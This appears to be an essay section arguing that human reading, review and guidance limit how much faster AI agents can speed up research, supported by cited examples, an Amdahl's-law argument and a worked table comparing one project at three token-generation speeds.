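People read at the same speed however fast a model writes. Agents writing nonstop at 50 tokens per second would produce about 8 million tokens, or 6 million words, in 5.7 agent-workdays. A skilled reader would need about 340 hours to read them. Agents spend part of their time waiting for programs, and most of what they write is intermediate reasoning, but reading even 1% of those words would take more than three hours a day.

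A field report by OpenAI and academic partners describes eight cases in which agents updated scientific software. Much of the researchers' work has already shifted from writing code to verifying the results, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*. The agents could make old programs run faster but couldn't judge whether the science was right.

Automated tests catch only some of the problems. When METR (2025) gave early-2025 agents 18 real programming tasks, they often wrote code that worked but that a project couldn't use without changes, because it lacked tests, was badly formatted or was low quality. Models have improved a lot since then, though interviewees at OpenAI still complained of "AI slop" in 2026.

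Even in mathematics, publishing results faster can create more checking work. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

Faster generation also means that agents ask for help more often. Suppose an agent needs guidance after every three eight-hour days of human-equivalent work. It would need someone about every five hours at five times human speed, and about every 12 minutes at 125 times. A researcher with four of the faster agents would get a new question about every three minutes. Unless agents also become more reliable, the researcher will soon be the slowest part of the process.

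More capable models can raise the limit on how much research speeds up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to be done. In this model, greater efficiency increases how much work AI does with a given amount of compute, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. By Amdahl's law, if people still do 20% of the work, research can't speed up more than fivefold, however fast AI generates tokens. Reducing their share to 5% raises the limit to 20-fold.

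### One project at three speeds

Suppose an agent tests a new way to train a small language model over 20 rounds, each of which depends on the results of the last. In each round it writes 180,000 tokens of reasoning and code, spends 6 minutes on builds and tests, and trains a model for 2 hours. A researcher reviews the work for an hour after every fifth round.

| Hours spent on | 50 tokens per second | 500 tokens per second | 5,000 tokens per second |
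|---|---|---|---|
| Generating tokens | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Builds and tests | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Human review | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **66** | **48** | **46.2** |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Total without training runs | 26 | 8 | 6.2 |
| Speedup without training runs | 1 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The first tenfold increase saves 18 hours, and the second saves less than two hours. A software project with the same steps but no training runs gains much more. At the highest speed, human review takes up nearly two thirds of that project's time.

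The table assumes that the researcher is free whenever the agent stops. If each review has to wait six hours, for instance because the agent finishes at night, all the totals rise by 24 hours. The software project then takes 50 hours at the lowest speed and about 30 at the highest, so generating tokens 100 times faster makes the project only 1.7 times as fast.

The agent could also use its speed to plan better. Suppose writing ten times as many tokens lets it choose its experiments more carefully and halve the training time. At 5,000 tokens per second, the writing still takes only 2 hours, and the project takes 28 hours instead of 46. At 500 tokens per second, the writing takes 20 hours, which uses up nearly all the time saved on training, so the project takes 46 hours instead of 48. The additional 32 million tokens would cost about $1,600 at GPT-6 Astra's Standard price, and more in a faster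 tier.
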